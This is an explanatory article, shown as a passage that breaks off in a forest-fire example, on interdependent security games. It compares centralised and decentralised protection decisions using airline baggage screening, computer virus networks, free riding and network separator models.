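# Centralised and decentralised defence in interdependent security games

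## The problem and the basic model

An interdependent security game is a mathematical model of a group whose members each decide how much to protect themselves, and each member's risk depends partly on the others' decisions. The members may be airlines that exchange luggage, computers on one network, flats in one building, or people who can infect one another. Economists and computer scientists use these games to study whether separate decisions yield enough protection, and whether a single decision-maker for the whole group would do better. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022), a study of agents who secure themselves jointly, traces the literature to *Interdependent Security* (2003), in which Howard Kunreuther of the University of Pennsylvania and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University asked whether an airline has enough reason to screen luggage when other airlines may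 not.

### What makes security interdependent

A fire that starts in one flat can damage the flat next door, whether or not the neighbour has sprinklers. A single trader in the Singapore branch of Barings brought down the whole bank. The North American power failure of August 2003 began in Ohio and had its worst effects hundreds of miles away. In each case a member of a network (a node) suffered from a weakness elsewhere. Contagion is the spread of damage from one node to others. A spillover, which economists call an externality, is the effect of one node's protection on the risk of others. Spillovers can be good, as when a sprinkler keeps a fire from spreading, or bad, as when a visible burglar alarm sends the burglar to another house.

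In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) identify three features of interdependent security problems. The risk to one agent depends on the actions of others. Chance plays a part, so an unprotected agent may escape harm. Damage also counts only once, so a second bomb on an aircraft that has already exploded destroys nothing more. They argue that together these features are enough to allow an equilibrium with too little protection. The dependence on others is mostly responsible for this result, while the rule that damage counts only once has a narrower effect, as the arithmetic below shows.

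### Players, choices and yardsticks

In Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, the players are "selfish but non-malicious": each wants to keep down its own risk and its own spending, and none wishes the others harm. If node *i* would lose L_i in an incident, pays C_i per unit of protection and chooses the amount x_i, its expected cost is

L_i f_i(x) + C_i x_i

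where f_i(x) is the probability of an incident at node *i*, given the choices x of every node. The whole interdependence sits in that function, because x includes other people's choices. Protection may be a yes-or-no matter, like buying a screening machine, or a matter of degree, like the hours that a firm spends on monitoring its network.

Most of these models leave the attacker out of the game and treat the danger as a random threat, whose first target does not depend on who has protection. This describes infections and accidents well, but a terrorist or a hacker may be a strategic attacker, who looks at the defences before choosing a target.

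Analysts then compare two outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. It is stable, but it may be bad for everyone. The social optimum is the protection plan with the lowest total of losses and protection costs. Laszka and colleagues point out that it need not be fair, since the cheapest plan overall may put the expense on a few nodes for the benefit of the rest. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. A value of 1 means that the worst equilibrium costs no more than the social optimum, and a value of 1.5 means that it costs 50% more. Measuring the inefficiency of decentralised investment is still the main use of equilibria in the field, and *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a reason for computing them quickly.

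### What "centralised" can mean

Under centralised defence, a single defender chooses the protection for every node and takes into account the losses of all of them. Under decentralised defence, each node, or each owner of a group of nodes, chooses its own protection and considers only its own losses and costs. A network of a hundred nodes might have one defender, a hundred, or a number in between, such as five. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) studies an intermediate case in which each defender protects many targets.

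These definitions concern who decides. In ordinary speech, "centralised" also covers who pays and who carries out the work, and a system can be centralised in some of these respects but not others. At Kansas City International Airport, Michigan Public (2026) reported, private employees check identity documents and screen passengers and bags, and a team from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency for transport security, audits them against procedures that the agency sets. The TSA also contracts with the screening company and funds it, according to a 2008 web page on the agency's *Screening Partnership Program*, which lets airports opt for private screeners.

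Security decisions can also be divided between a central authority and private contractors. PBS's *What to know about TSA Gold* contrasts a new federal programme for private screening with the older scheme, which requires contractors to use technology that TSA provides. Security standards and oversight remain federal under the new programme.

Other combinations are possible. A law that makes every airline screen at its own expense centralises only the decision. A subsidy for airlines that choose to screen centralises part of the payment but leaves the decision to each airline. The theory is concerned with who decides and whose losses the decider counts. Payment matters only insofar as it changes what separate deciders choose. The basic model leaves out who does the screening, because Kunreuther and Heal assume that screening always works once an airline has bought it.

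### Two airlines

The basic model has two identical airlines that check in luggage and transfer some of it to each other. Each can screen the bags it checks in, at a cost of c per trip. If an airline does not screen, a bomb in its bags destroys its own plane with probability p, and is transferred to the other airline and destroys a plane there with probability q. An airline whose plane is destroyed loses L. Neither airline has time to check the bags transferred from the other. Every airline except El Al left transferred bags unchecked at the time, and the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had travelled as transferred luggage.

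The standard numbers come from the manuscript of the article, Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*: p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 185. The probabilities are far higher than any real ones, which keeps the arithmetic legible. The expected costs are these:

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | Each pays c = 185 | Airline 1: c + qL = 285; Airline 2: pL = 200 |
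| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1: pL = 200; Airline 2: c + qL = 285 | Each pays pL + (1−p)qL = 280 |

The factor (1−p) in the last cell reflects the rule that damage counts only once. Heal and Kunreuther explain in *Game Theory and Interdependencies* that a transferred bomb matters to an airline only if a bomb of its own has not already done the damage.

When Airline 2 screens, Airline 1 pays 185 if it screens and 200 if it does not, so it screens. When Airline 2 does not screen, Airline 1 pays 285 if it screens and 280 if it does not, so it does not screen. The same reasoning applies to Airline 2. There are therefore two Nash equilibria: both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at a cost of 280 each.

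The same comparisons give the general thresholds. If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile when c is below pL, which is 200. If the other does not screen, screening is worthwhile when c + qL is less than pL + (1−p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1−q), or 180. The second threshold is lower because in one case in ten a bomb transferred from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway, so screening is worth a tenth less. Two equilibria exist when c lies between pL(1−q) and pL. The manuscript at one point gives this range backwards, as pL < c < pL(1−q), which no cost can satisfy, but gives the correct order a few pages later.

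With no screening, a single owner of both airlines would expect to lose a total of 560 per trip. Screening at one airline cuts this to 300, saving 260, and screening at the other saves a further 300. Because the second saving is larger than the first, the owner will want to screen at both airlines or neither, and the break-even cost per airline is the average of the two savings, c = pL + (1−p)qL = 280. The owner's choice is also socially optimal if L includes everything that society loses in a crash. If the airlines bear only part of the loss to passengers and people on the ground, even a single owner will screen too little.

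| Cost of screening, c | Equilibrium with separate owners | Choice of a single owner | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Both screen | 1 |
| 180 to 200 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screen | 1.56 falling to 1.40 |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen | 1.40 falling to 1 |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens | 1 |

When the screening cost c is between 180 and 200, the airlines face a coordination problem, because each wants to screen only if it is confident enough that the other will. At c = 185, an airline gains 15 by screening if the other screens and loses 5 if the other does not, so it should screen if it thinks the chance that the other will screen is above one in four. At c = 195, it gains 5 or loses 15, so the chance must be above three in four. If both airlines believe that an agreement to screen will hold, it needs no enforcement,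 since neither gains by breaking it.

When c is between 200 and 280, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. If c is 240, each airline pays 240 when both screen and 280 when neither does. But if only one screens, it pays 340 and the other pays 200. Each airline therefore prefers not to screen, whatever the other does. Trust doesn't help, because even an airline that was certain the other would screen would still stop screening. Getting both to screen requires changing the costs or having someone else make the decision.

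### How much of the problem is coordination

Kunreuther and Heal emphasise the coordination case because it distinguishes their problem from the prisoner's dilemma and suggests that a nudge might be enough. The example makes this case look larger than it would be at realistic probabilities. The range of costs with two equilibria has a width of q as a fraction of pL, which is a tenth in the example. If p and q are each one in a million per trip, that range shrinks to a millionth of pL, while the dilemma still covers every cost from pL to almost twice pL. Nearly all the underprotection against a rare catastrophe is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is calculated per trip for two airlines.

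The reason is the rule that damage counts only once. The general model in Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* (2004) represents this rule with a parameter α: at α = 1 an airline can suffer only one of the two losses, and at α = 0 the losses add up in full. In the baggage problem, the threshold when the other airline does not screen becomes pL(1−αq). At α = 0 this equals pL, the threshold when the other airline does screen, so the coordination range disappears. The dilemma range widens from 200–280 to 200–300. The chance of tipping, in which a change by a few nodes makes it worthwhile for all the rest to follow, disappears along with the coordination range. Heal and Kunreuther prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, no group of agents can tip the others unless α is above zero.

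The coordination case becomes important again when the total risk from others is large. This can happen when risk is counted over the life of a firm instead of a single trip. In the April 2002 first version of the article, Kunreuther and Heal remark that a single bombing was enough to finish Pan American Airways as a company. A firm that can be ruined only once has less reason to guard against its own errors if someone else's may well ruin it first. The total risk can also be large when there are many neighbours, each of whom can pass on the same infection.

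### From two airlines to many

With n identical airlines, Kunreuther and Heal let a dangerous transferred bag go to any of the other n−1 with equal probability. An unscreened airline therefore sends a bomb to one particular airline with probability q/(n−1). If none of the others screens, the chance that all n−1 of them fail to send one is [1−q/(n−1)] multiplied by itself n−1 times. The expected loss that they impose on an airline which does screen is

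X(n,0) = {1 − [1 − q/(n−1)]^(n−1)} L

where the zero stands for the number of other airlines that screen. With q = 0.1 and L = 1000, X is 100 for two airlines, 97.5 for three and about 95.7 for ten, and it settles towards (1−e^(−q))L, or 95.2, as the number grows. The manuscript prints 19.1 for ten airlines. That figure is p times X, the amount by which the threshold falls, and the threshold that Kunreuther and Heal derive from it is right: an airline will screen even if nobody else does when

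c < p[L − X(n,0)] = 180.9

If every other airline screens, the cost threshold for screening is still pL = 200. A single owner of all ten airlines would screen everywhere at any cost up to pL + (1−p)X(10,0), about 276.5. Going from two airlines to ten moves these thresholds very little, because a bomb explodes only once and more airlines spread the same danger over more planes.

Even in the extreme case where q is 1 and the number of airlines is unlimited, X is 63 per cent of L. Screening would then keep 37 per cent of the value that it has for an isolated airline. (The appendix by Heal and Kunreuther gives 63 per cent for this value too, which confuses the loss with what is left.)

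Identical airlines also make the same choice in equilibrium. If all but one screened, each of those screening would find it worthwhile despite having one neighbour that does not screen. The remaining airline's neighbours would all screen, so screening would be worth even more to it, and it would want to screen too. Airlines that differ can make different choices. In the two-airline example, if screening costs the first airline 205 and the second 175, the second screens whatever the first does, and the first never screens. For this to happen, the two costs must differ by more than pqL, which is 20 in the example.

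Computer networks behave differently as they grow, because a virus that has damaged one machine can still damage others. Kunreuther and Heal take p as the chance that an unprotected computer catches a virus and q as the chance that it passes the virus to any given other machine. If the other n−1 machines are all unprotected, the expected loss they impose on an owner is [1−(1−q)^(n−1)]L, which approaches L as n grows. With the numbers used above, the highest cost at which that owner will buy protection is 180 on a network of two machines, 77.5 on a network of ten and just over 1 on a network of fifty. If all the other machines are protected, it is 200 whatever the size of the network. On a network of fifty machines, almost any cost below 200 therefore leaves two equilibria. Small individual risks of contagion can add up to a serious coordination problem if the same threat can damage many targets.

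### Complements and substitutes

So far, protection by one node has made protection more attractive to the others, but it can also make protection less attractive to them. Economists call protection choices strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, who asked in *Multimarket Oligopoly* whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers what its competitors gain from being more aggressive themselves. Baggage screening is a strategic complement, since the most an airline will pay for it rises from 180 to 200 once the other airline screens. If screening also stopped every transferred bomb, as a fully effective vaccine stops infection from other people, it would be a strategic substitute, and the most an airline would pay would fall from 280 to 200 once the other screened.

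In Heal and Kunreuther's general model, the effect of careless neighbours on a node's incentive to protect itself depends on whether its protection also blocks danger from others. If protection does nothing against that danger, as with airline screening, careless neighbours make it less valuable because they may still cause the loss it was meant to prevent. If protection blocks the danger completely, as with vaccination, careless neighbours are the main reason to have it. Both kinds of protection make others safer, but only screening is complementary, meaning that one airline's screening increases other airlines' incentive to screen.

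Free riding, which means spending less on protection because one benefits from what others spend, occurs when protective efforts are substitutes. In the simplest of the three models that Nowrouzi and colleagues use, where effort is a matter of degree, a node's best effort is the amount it would choose alone minus the protection that spills over from its neighbours. A node that would choose 10 units alone chooses 7 when its neighbours supply the equivalent of 3, and none once they supply 10. Airlines in the baggage model leave bags unscreened because they ignore the harm they do to one another and, within the coordination range, because they expect the others to be careless. Unlike a free rider, an airline never has a reason to do less because a neighbour is more careful.

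## The case for a single defender

A single defender cannot free ride, because it has no one else's spending to rely on. It also counts every loss in the network, so it has no reason to ignore the risk one node passes to another. These advantages matter most in large networks and in networks where a few nodes are far more important than the rest.

### Who does the work

How much harm free riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what each person supplies, and added two other rules. Everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone supplies under the weakest-link rule, and the largest under the best-shot rule.

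In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian applied all three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of several people. He illustrates them with a city wall. In the "total effort" case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, only the least effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the greatest effort counts.

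In the model, owner *i* gains v_i if the system works and pays c_i for each unit of effort x_i. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. Each owner maximises

P(F)v_i − c_i x_i

and a single defender maximises the total of these payoffs. To put numbers on it, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that each further unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Owner A gains 4 from a working system and pays 1 per unit of effort. Owner B gains 12 and pays 2.

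| What counts | Separate owners | Chance it works | Single defender | Chance it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | B supplies 1.79, A nothing | 0.83 | A supplies 2.77, B nothing | 0.94 |
| Smallest effort | Equal efforts, anywhere from 0 to 1.39 | 0 to 0.75 | Each supplies 1.67 | 0.81 |
| Largest effort | B alone supplies 1.79, or A alone 1.39 | 0.83 or 0.75 | A supplies 2.77, B nothing | 0.94 |

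When protection depends on the sum of the owners' efforts, A wants a total of 1.39 and B wants 1.79. Once B has supplied 1.79, A has no reason to add anything. Varian shows that in this case the owner with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always does all the work, and everyone else free rides. A single defender weighs the cost of effort against the combined benefit of 16, so it wants more effort and has A supply it, because A's effort costs less. Owners who choose separately therefore provide too little protection, and in this example it comes from the owner whose effort costs more.

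The single defender's plan raises the total payoff from 9.75 to 12.23, but A would not volunteer for it because A's own payoff falls from 3.33 to 0.98. B gains more than twice what A loses. Separate owners could reach the same plan only if B paid A to do the work.

Letting the owners move in turn does not help. If B can commit first, it does nothing and leaves A to supply all the effort, 1.39, and the chance that the system works drops to 0.75. Varian proves that, when reliability depends on the sum of efforts, moving in turn never gives more reliability than moving simultaneously, and may give less.

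Adding owners widens the gap. If every owner gains 4 and pays 1, separate owners supply a total of 1.39 regardless of their number, and the system fails one time in four. A single defender acting for ten such owners supplies 3.69, and the system fails one time in forty.

A single defender has much less to do under the weakest-link rule. Neither owner gains by exceeding the other's effort, so each matches the other up to the level it wants for itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tests the theory that free riding should be least under this rule and greatest under best-shot. Both owners may still settle on a low level, since every pair of equal efforts from zero to 1.39 is an equilibrium. Varian expects them to reach the highest of these, because both prefer it. If the owners are identical, that equilibrium is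 also the social optimum, however many owners there are, and a single defender could add only the assurance that they will reach it.

Owners who differ make less effort than is optimal even in their best equilibrium, because the least willing owner sets the level for all. When many owners gain equally from the system but have different costs, the highest cost determines the equilibrium effort, while the average cost determines the optimum. A large, mixed group is therefore likely to need central direction more than a small, uniform one.

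Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the case where efforts add up, with B supplying all the effort. The numbers in the table also allow an equilibrium in which A supplies it all. If A has supplied 1.39, B cannot add to that amount and would have to supply more than 1.39 itself to improve on it. B gets 9 by relying on A and at most 6.42 by taking over, so it relies on A. Either owner may therefore end up as the only contributor, and in either case would supply less than the single defender wants.

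### Two measures that can each save the system

Free riding can also be partial, with every owner contributing something but not enough. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, give an example with two owners of a common system. Each chooses the probability that its own protective measure will work, x for one owner and y for the other. The system survives if at least one measure works, which has probability x + y − xy. The first owner's payoff is

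V(x + y − xy) − (c/2)x²

where V is the value of survival to each owner and c sets the cost of protection. The square means that each further improvement costs more than the last. The second owner's payoff has the same form.

A small increase in x helps only if the other measure fails, so per unit it is worth V(1−y) to the first owner and costs cx. The owner raises x until these are equal, at x = (V/c)(1−y), and so does less when the other measure is more reliable. In equilibrium, each owner chooses V/(V+c). With V = 1 and c = 3, that is 1/4, and the system survives with probability 1 − (3/4)², or about 0.44.

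A single defender maximises the sum of the two owners' payoffs. Each measure is worth twice as much to this defender as to an individual owner, because both owners benefit when it works. When c is greater than 2V, the defender's best choice for each measure is 2V/(c+2V), which here is 2/5. The system then survives with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 0.64, and each owner's payoff, after the cost of the extra protection, rises from 0.34 to 0.40.

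Both owners prefer this plan to the equilibrium, whereas A in the earlier example did not. But a promise to follow it would not hold, because if one owner chooses 2/5, the other does best by cutting its own measure to 1/5. This raises its payoff to 0.46 and leaves the owner who kept the promise with 0.28, less than in the equilibrium. Something must therefore bind the owners to the plan, and the most direct way is to have a single decision-maker.

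The two owners would do better if each expected no protection from the other. Each would then choose 1/3 and get 0.39. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this comparison to show that players who cautiously prepare for the worst the other could do can both end up better off than in equilibrium. But 1/3 is still below 2/5, because a cautious owner ignores what its protection is worth to the other.

Free riding can be harmless in one version of this example. If c is below V, there is an equilibrium in which one owner makes its measure certain to work and the other spends nothing. A single defender would choose the same protection, since a second measure would be wasted. But the owners might instead settle on the equilibrium in which both contribute and the system can still fail. Central direction could therefore still help, but only by deciding which owner provides the protection.

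### Larger networks

A single defender also becomes more useful as a network grows, if one threat can damage every node. In Kunreuther and Heal's computer-virus variant, the most that an owner will pay when nobody else protects falls towards zero as the network grows, while the single defender's willingness to pay rises. If no machine is protected, each has an expected loss of pL + (1−p)X, where X is the expected loss that the others would impose on a protected machine. Protecting every machine removes all of this loss and, as with two airlines, the defender protects all of them or none. The table uses the earlier values of p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1000.

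| Network | Most an owner will pay if nobody else protects | Most a single defender will pay per node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 computers | 180 | 280 |
| 10 airlines | 181 | 277 |
| 10 computers | 77 | 690 |
| 50 computers | 1 | 995 |

On a network of fifty machines, protecting every machine at a cost of 2 each would prevent an expected loss of 995 per machine, but no owner would buy the protection alone. Because of the network's size, protection is very valuable when every machine has it and nearly worthless when only one does.

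At costs below 200, part of this gap is a coordination problem, so a defender who secured enough machines could leave the remaining owners to protect their own. This is also harder on larger networks. At a cost of 100, an owner will protect its machine if no more than six others are unprotected, so the defender would have to secure three machines on a network of ten, but 43 on a network of fifty. At costs between 200 and 995, an owner on the larger network won't protect its machine however many of its neighbours are protected, although a single defender would protect every machine.

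A node's incentive to defend itself depends on how many other nodes can pass a threat to it, and this number need not grow with the network. Kunreuther and Heal use fire as an example. An insurance agent told Heal that a serious fire in his apartment building would usually destroy the floor where it started and damage two floors above and two below. A flat is therefore in danger only from fires on its own floor and the two floors on either side, so adding storeys beyond those does not weaken its owner's reason to install a sprinkler. The argument from size applies fully only to threats that can spread from any node to all the others.

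In most networks, some owners also have many more contacts than others. With the numbers above, an owner with two unprotected contacts will pay up to 162 for protection, and an owner with twenty will pay only 24. If protection costs 100, only the first owner buys it. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) has a similar result for two-factor authentication, which asks for a code from the user's phone as well as a password. The extra step keeps strangers out of an email account but does not stop an infected attachment from a friend. People with many contacts therefore have the least reason to turn it on, although an infection spreads furthest through them. People with few contacts pay for protection, even though theirs does the least to make the network safer.

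### Protecting the right node

When nodes differ this much, a single defender can save money as well as prevent losses by protecting a few nodes and leaving the others exposed. *Contagion Risk and Network Design* (Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, 2015) studies a network whose members benefit from being connected. In its main example, a connected group of k nodes is worth k², so each member gets k. Protecting a node costs c. A strategic attacker sees which nodes are protected and then infects one. If that node is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise, the infection destroys it and every node it can reach through unprotected nodes.

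In a star of 30 nodes, 29 outer nodes each connect only to the centre. With no protection, one infection destroys the whole network. A single defender protects only the centre. The attacker can then destroy one outer node, and the remaining 29 nodes are worth 29² = 841, less the cost c of protecting the centre. Protecting every outer node as well would raise the network's value to 30² = 900, but this gain of 59 justifies the extra cost of 29c only if c is below about 2.03.

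At c = 20, the single defender's plan gives total welfare of 841 − 20 = 821. Separate owners may instead all protect their nodes, which gives each of them 30 − 20 = 10. This is an equilibrium because an owner who stopped paying would have the only vulnerable node, and the attacker would destroy it. Total welfare is then 900 − 600 = 300. The owners of the outer nodes together spend 580 to prevent a loss of 59, because each pays to send the attacker elsewhere.

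This outcome is possible at c = 20 but not inevitable. In the 2015 model the attacker picks a definite target, whose owner would rather buy protection, so protecting only the centre cannot be an equilibrium. In a later version of the paper, *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal let the attacker choose at random among equally good targets. If only the centre has protection, each outer node then faces a one in 29 risk of attack. Its owner expects 28 without protection and would get 9 with it, so the owner accepts the risk. Separate owners can therefore reach the single defender's plan, with welfare of 821, but they can also end up with welfare of 300.

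When protection costs c = 40, the owners have no such good equilibrium. No node can get more than 30 from the network, so no owner will pay 40 to protect one. The attacker then destroys all 30 nodes, and welfare is 0. A single defender would still protect the centre, because this saves 841 for the network and leaves 841 − 40 = 801 after the cost of protection. The owner of the centre would receive only 29 of the 841.

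The same star produces far too much protection at one cost and none at another. A rule requiring owners to spend more would not improve the outcome at c = 20, since they may already be spending thirty times what the single defender would.

A planner who could choose the connections but not the protection could recover part of the loss. At c = 20, Cerdeiro and colleagues would split the network into a star of 23 nodes and a separate group of seven. The centre of the star protects itself, the attacker destroys the group of seven, and welfare is 23² − 20 = 509. At c = 40, they would make two groups of 15 and lose one of them, which leaves 225. Both results improve on the worst that separate owners do on the full star, and both fall well short of what a single defender achieves by protecting one node. (How far such losses can go in general is a matter for the later section on the cost of separate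 choice.)

### Separators and transversals

On a star, the node to protect is obvious. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, ask how a defender should choose which nodes to protect in a network of any shape. Their attacker can remove several nodes and pays a fixed cost for each. Damage does not spread, so an attack destroys only the unprotected nodes it hits. It can still do great harm by breaking the network apart, since a connected group is worth more than the same nodes split into separate groups.

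A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network into more pieces. The centre of a star is a separator by itself. In a ring, any two nodes that are not neighbours form a separator. Dziubiński and Goyal concentrate on essential separators, where removing only some of the nodes would leave the network in fewer pieces than removing all of them.

The defender can block a separator by protecting just one of its nodes, because the attacker must remove them all to split the network. A transversal is a set of nodes that includes at least one from every separator on a given list. Suppose the attacker could split a network by removing nodes 1 and 2, or nodes 1 and 3. Protecting nodes 2 and 3 would block both attacks, but so would protecting node 1 alone, at half the cost.

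Dziubiński and Goyal prove that an optimal defence either protects every node or forms a minimal transversal of the separators it blocks, so that leaving out any protected node would unblock one of them. This is because a connected group becomes more valuable with each node added. If protecting one node merely for its own sake is worthwhile, so is protecting the next, and so on until every node is protected. The nodes in such a transversal are often not those that rank highest on the usual measures of network importance, such as the number of connections.

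Separate owners can miss the best transversal in several ways. The simplest is that a vital node's share of the benefit may not cover the cost of its protection. In the 30-node star, suppose protecting a node costs 40 and attacking one costs 100. The centre would get only 30 by protecting itself, so it does not, and the attacker removes it. Under Dziubiński and Goyal's payoffs, the 29 outer nodes are then still worth 1 each, although they put welfare after such an attack at zero. A single defender would protect the centre, deter any attack and keep 860 after the cost of protection.

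Owners may also fail to act because each is waiting for another. For example, two connected hubs might each have four outer nodes, with protection costing 8 and an attack costing 20 per node. If both hubs buy protection, no attack is worthwhile, each hub gets 10 − 8 = 2, and total welfare is 100 − 16 = 84. If neither does, the attacker removes both and leaves eight isolated nodes, with a total welfare of 8. A hub that bought protection alone would survive in a group of five and get a benefit of 5, less than the cost of 8. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. As the hubs gain more outer nodes and costs rise to match, the ratio of total welfare in the good equilibrium to that in the bad one grows without limit.

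The remaining failure is duplicated protection. One of Dziubiński and Goyal's examples has eleven nodes and five separators. Each separator is a pair of nodes, and one node belongs to all five pairs. Protecting that common node blocks an attack on any of the five. But if the owners of the other five nodes have each protected their own, the common node's owner has no reason to protect it, and none of the five can safely stop, because each one's protection is all that blocks one of the attacks. At a cost of 10 per node, the owners spend 50 where a single defender would spend 10, and welfare is 71 instead of 111.

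A single defender can also give up a valuable node on purpose, which Dziubiński and Goyal call a "queen sacrifice". Suppose nine nodes all connect to one another, and a tenth connects to just one of them. Attacking costs 16 per node, and protection costs 3.55 per node. If the defender leaves the linking node exposed, the attacker removes it and stops, which leaves a group of eight and one isolated node, worth 65 in total. If the defender protects only the linking node, the attacker removes two others, and the defender ends up with 64 − 3.55, or about 60. Protecting every node gives 64.5. The defender therefore does best by spending nothing and losing the linking node, even though that node's owner would have paid to protect it.

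### What the defender must know, do and want

All these comparisons assume that the single defender knows how the nodes connect, what protection costs at each one and how the attacker will respond. Mistakes can be serious, because a selective plan relies on a few protected nodes to save the whole network. Suppose the defender of the 30-node star protects an outer node, believing it is the centre. The attacker destroys the other 29, and at c = 20 welfare is 1 − 20 = −19. At this cost, a defender who is right less than about 38 per cent of the time does worse on average than separate owners who all protect themselves. At c = 40, separate owners do nothing, and a defender who is right one time in twenty does better than they do on average.

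Errors about cost matter as well. In the example with owners A and B, a defender who didn't know that A was cheaper and asked B to supply the 2.77 units would achieve total welfare of 9.45, less than the 9.75 the owners achieve on their own.

The defender must also be able to carry out its plan. It needs the authority to direct owners like A, who lose by taking part, or the money to compensate them. It has to find the right transversal, which may be difficult in a large network, and the protection has to work. Dziubiński and Goyal assume that a protected node is immune to attack, which they regard as a more substantial assumption than having the defender move before the attacker. If a plan depends on one node and that node's protection fails, the network has no other defence.

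Finally, the defender must care equally about every node's losses. Cerdeiro and colleagues assume a utilitarian planner, which maximises the sum of the payoffs and so accepts the loss of an outer node whenever that raises the total. An authority that answered mainly to the outer nodes might protect them all at great expense, and one that answered to a single region might ignore damage elsewhere.

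Some of these problems, however, can be solved by a defender who cares about only part of the network. On the star at c = 40, an owner who held the centre and two outer nodes would protect the centre without being told to. Even if the attacker destroyed one of its outer nodes, its other two nodes would be worth 58, which is more than protection costs. The result would match the single defender's plan, with welfare of 801, even though the other 27 of the 30 nodes had separate owners. At c = 600, the owner would need to hold the centre and 21 outer nodes. The share of the network that one decision-maker must treat as its own therefore grows with the cost of protection.

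## The case for decentralised defence

In some networks, owners who each act in their own interest choose the same plan that a single defender would, so a central defender would only add its running costs. In others, the owners' choices fall slightly short of the best plan but cope better when the threat changes. A central defender may also know less than the owners do, or favour some of them over others.

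### When separate choices are already efficient

Pelliccia (2020), in *Decentralized Defence of a (Directed) Network Structure*, studies a network in which goods flow along one-way links from producers to everyone else. Each node's owner has a fixed stock of defence and can divide it between their own node and others. A strategic attacker then tries to destroy one node, choosing the target that will disrupt the flow most. Pelliccia shows that, under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the owners divide their defence exactly as a central planner would to minimise the disruption. If the attack is random, the owners' allocation is likely to differ from the planner's.

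A node may give defence to other nodes because its own supplies pass through them. If every route from a producer to a node runs through a particular middleman, losing that middleman cuts off the node's supplies. In an earlier version, *Decentralised defence of a (directed) network structure* (2015), every node the attacker might target is a middleman or a producer. Adding links creates alternative routes, which leaves fewer middlemen and lowers the chance of a successful attack.

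A small example shows how the result can arise. A producer beyond the attacker's reach supplies a middleman, who passes goods on to three customers. The middleman and each customer gain 1 if they receive goods, and each of these four nodes has one unit of defence. An attack on a node with d units of defence succeeds with probability 1/(1+d). Destroying the middleman cuts off all four nodes, while destroying a customer cuts off only that customer.

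If every node keeps its own unit, the attacker strikes the middleman and cuts off two nodes on average. Each customer then gains by sending defence to the middleman, since that is where its supplies are at risk. It stops when it has so little left that the attacker would rather strike it directly, which happens once each customer has sent six-sevenths of its unit. The middleman now has about 3.6 units, and an attack on any node would cut off 0.875 nodes on average. A planner could not improve on this, because moving defence from any node would make that node a better target. (The example assumes that an attacker with equally good targets picks the middleman.)

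If the attack instead falls on one of the four nodes at random, a customer is as likely to be hit directly as to lose its middleman, so it gains nothing by sending defence away. All four nodes keep their own unit, and the attack cuts off 0.875 nodes on average. A planner would have each customer send 0.4 units to the middleman, because four nodes depend on the middleman and only one on each customer, and this would reduce the average to 0.78. Unlike a random attack, a strategic one aligns the owners' interests because it threatens all of them at the same point.

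The result also depends on the stock of defence being fixed, so nobody can save money by defending less. If the four nodes had to buy defence at 0.25 per unit, free riding would return: together they would buy one unit for the middleman, while a planner would buy three. In the 2015 version, Pelliccia finds that under imperfect information no node sends defence to another and the allocation is inefficient. A customer with a separate supply route also has no reason to help protect a middleman it does not use.

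Owners may not care about attacks on other nodes at all. Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023), in *Attack and interception in networks*, consider an attacker who must travel through the network to reach a target, as a bomb in transferred luggage passes through several airports. Each node can try to intercept the attacker, but loses only from attacks aimed at itself, so it ignores the protection it gives to nodes further along the path. When the nodes lie on a line, the attacker does worse against a single agency that coordinates interception than against nodes that act separately. Only the first target can lose from coordination, and it may need a subsidy to take part.

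Even where all of Pelliccia's conditions hold, separate owners only match the central plan. To prefer them, one needs some further advantage.

### Robustness in a forest fire

One such advantage is that a divided network may cope better with an unexpected threat. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) explores this with a model of forest fires. The forest is a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The owner of a cell can plant a tree there at a cost of c or leave the cell empty. Lightning then strikes one cell. If that cell has a tree, the fire destroys it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. Each owner wants to maximise the expected number of surviving trees minus the cost of planting. Owners can protect their trees by leaving cells empty as firebreaks, but they give up the trees that could have grown there.

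A single row of N cells is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose lightning is equally likely to strike any cell, and trees stand in runs of k with one empty cell between runs. A tree burns if lightning strikes anywhere in its run, which has probability k/N. Total welfare is then

N × k/(k+1) × (1 − k/N − c)

where k/(k+1) is the share of cells with trees. A single owner does best with k = √(N(1−c)+1) − 1. With 10,000 cells and a planting cost of 0.5, that means runs of about 70 trees and welfare of about 4,860.

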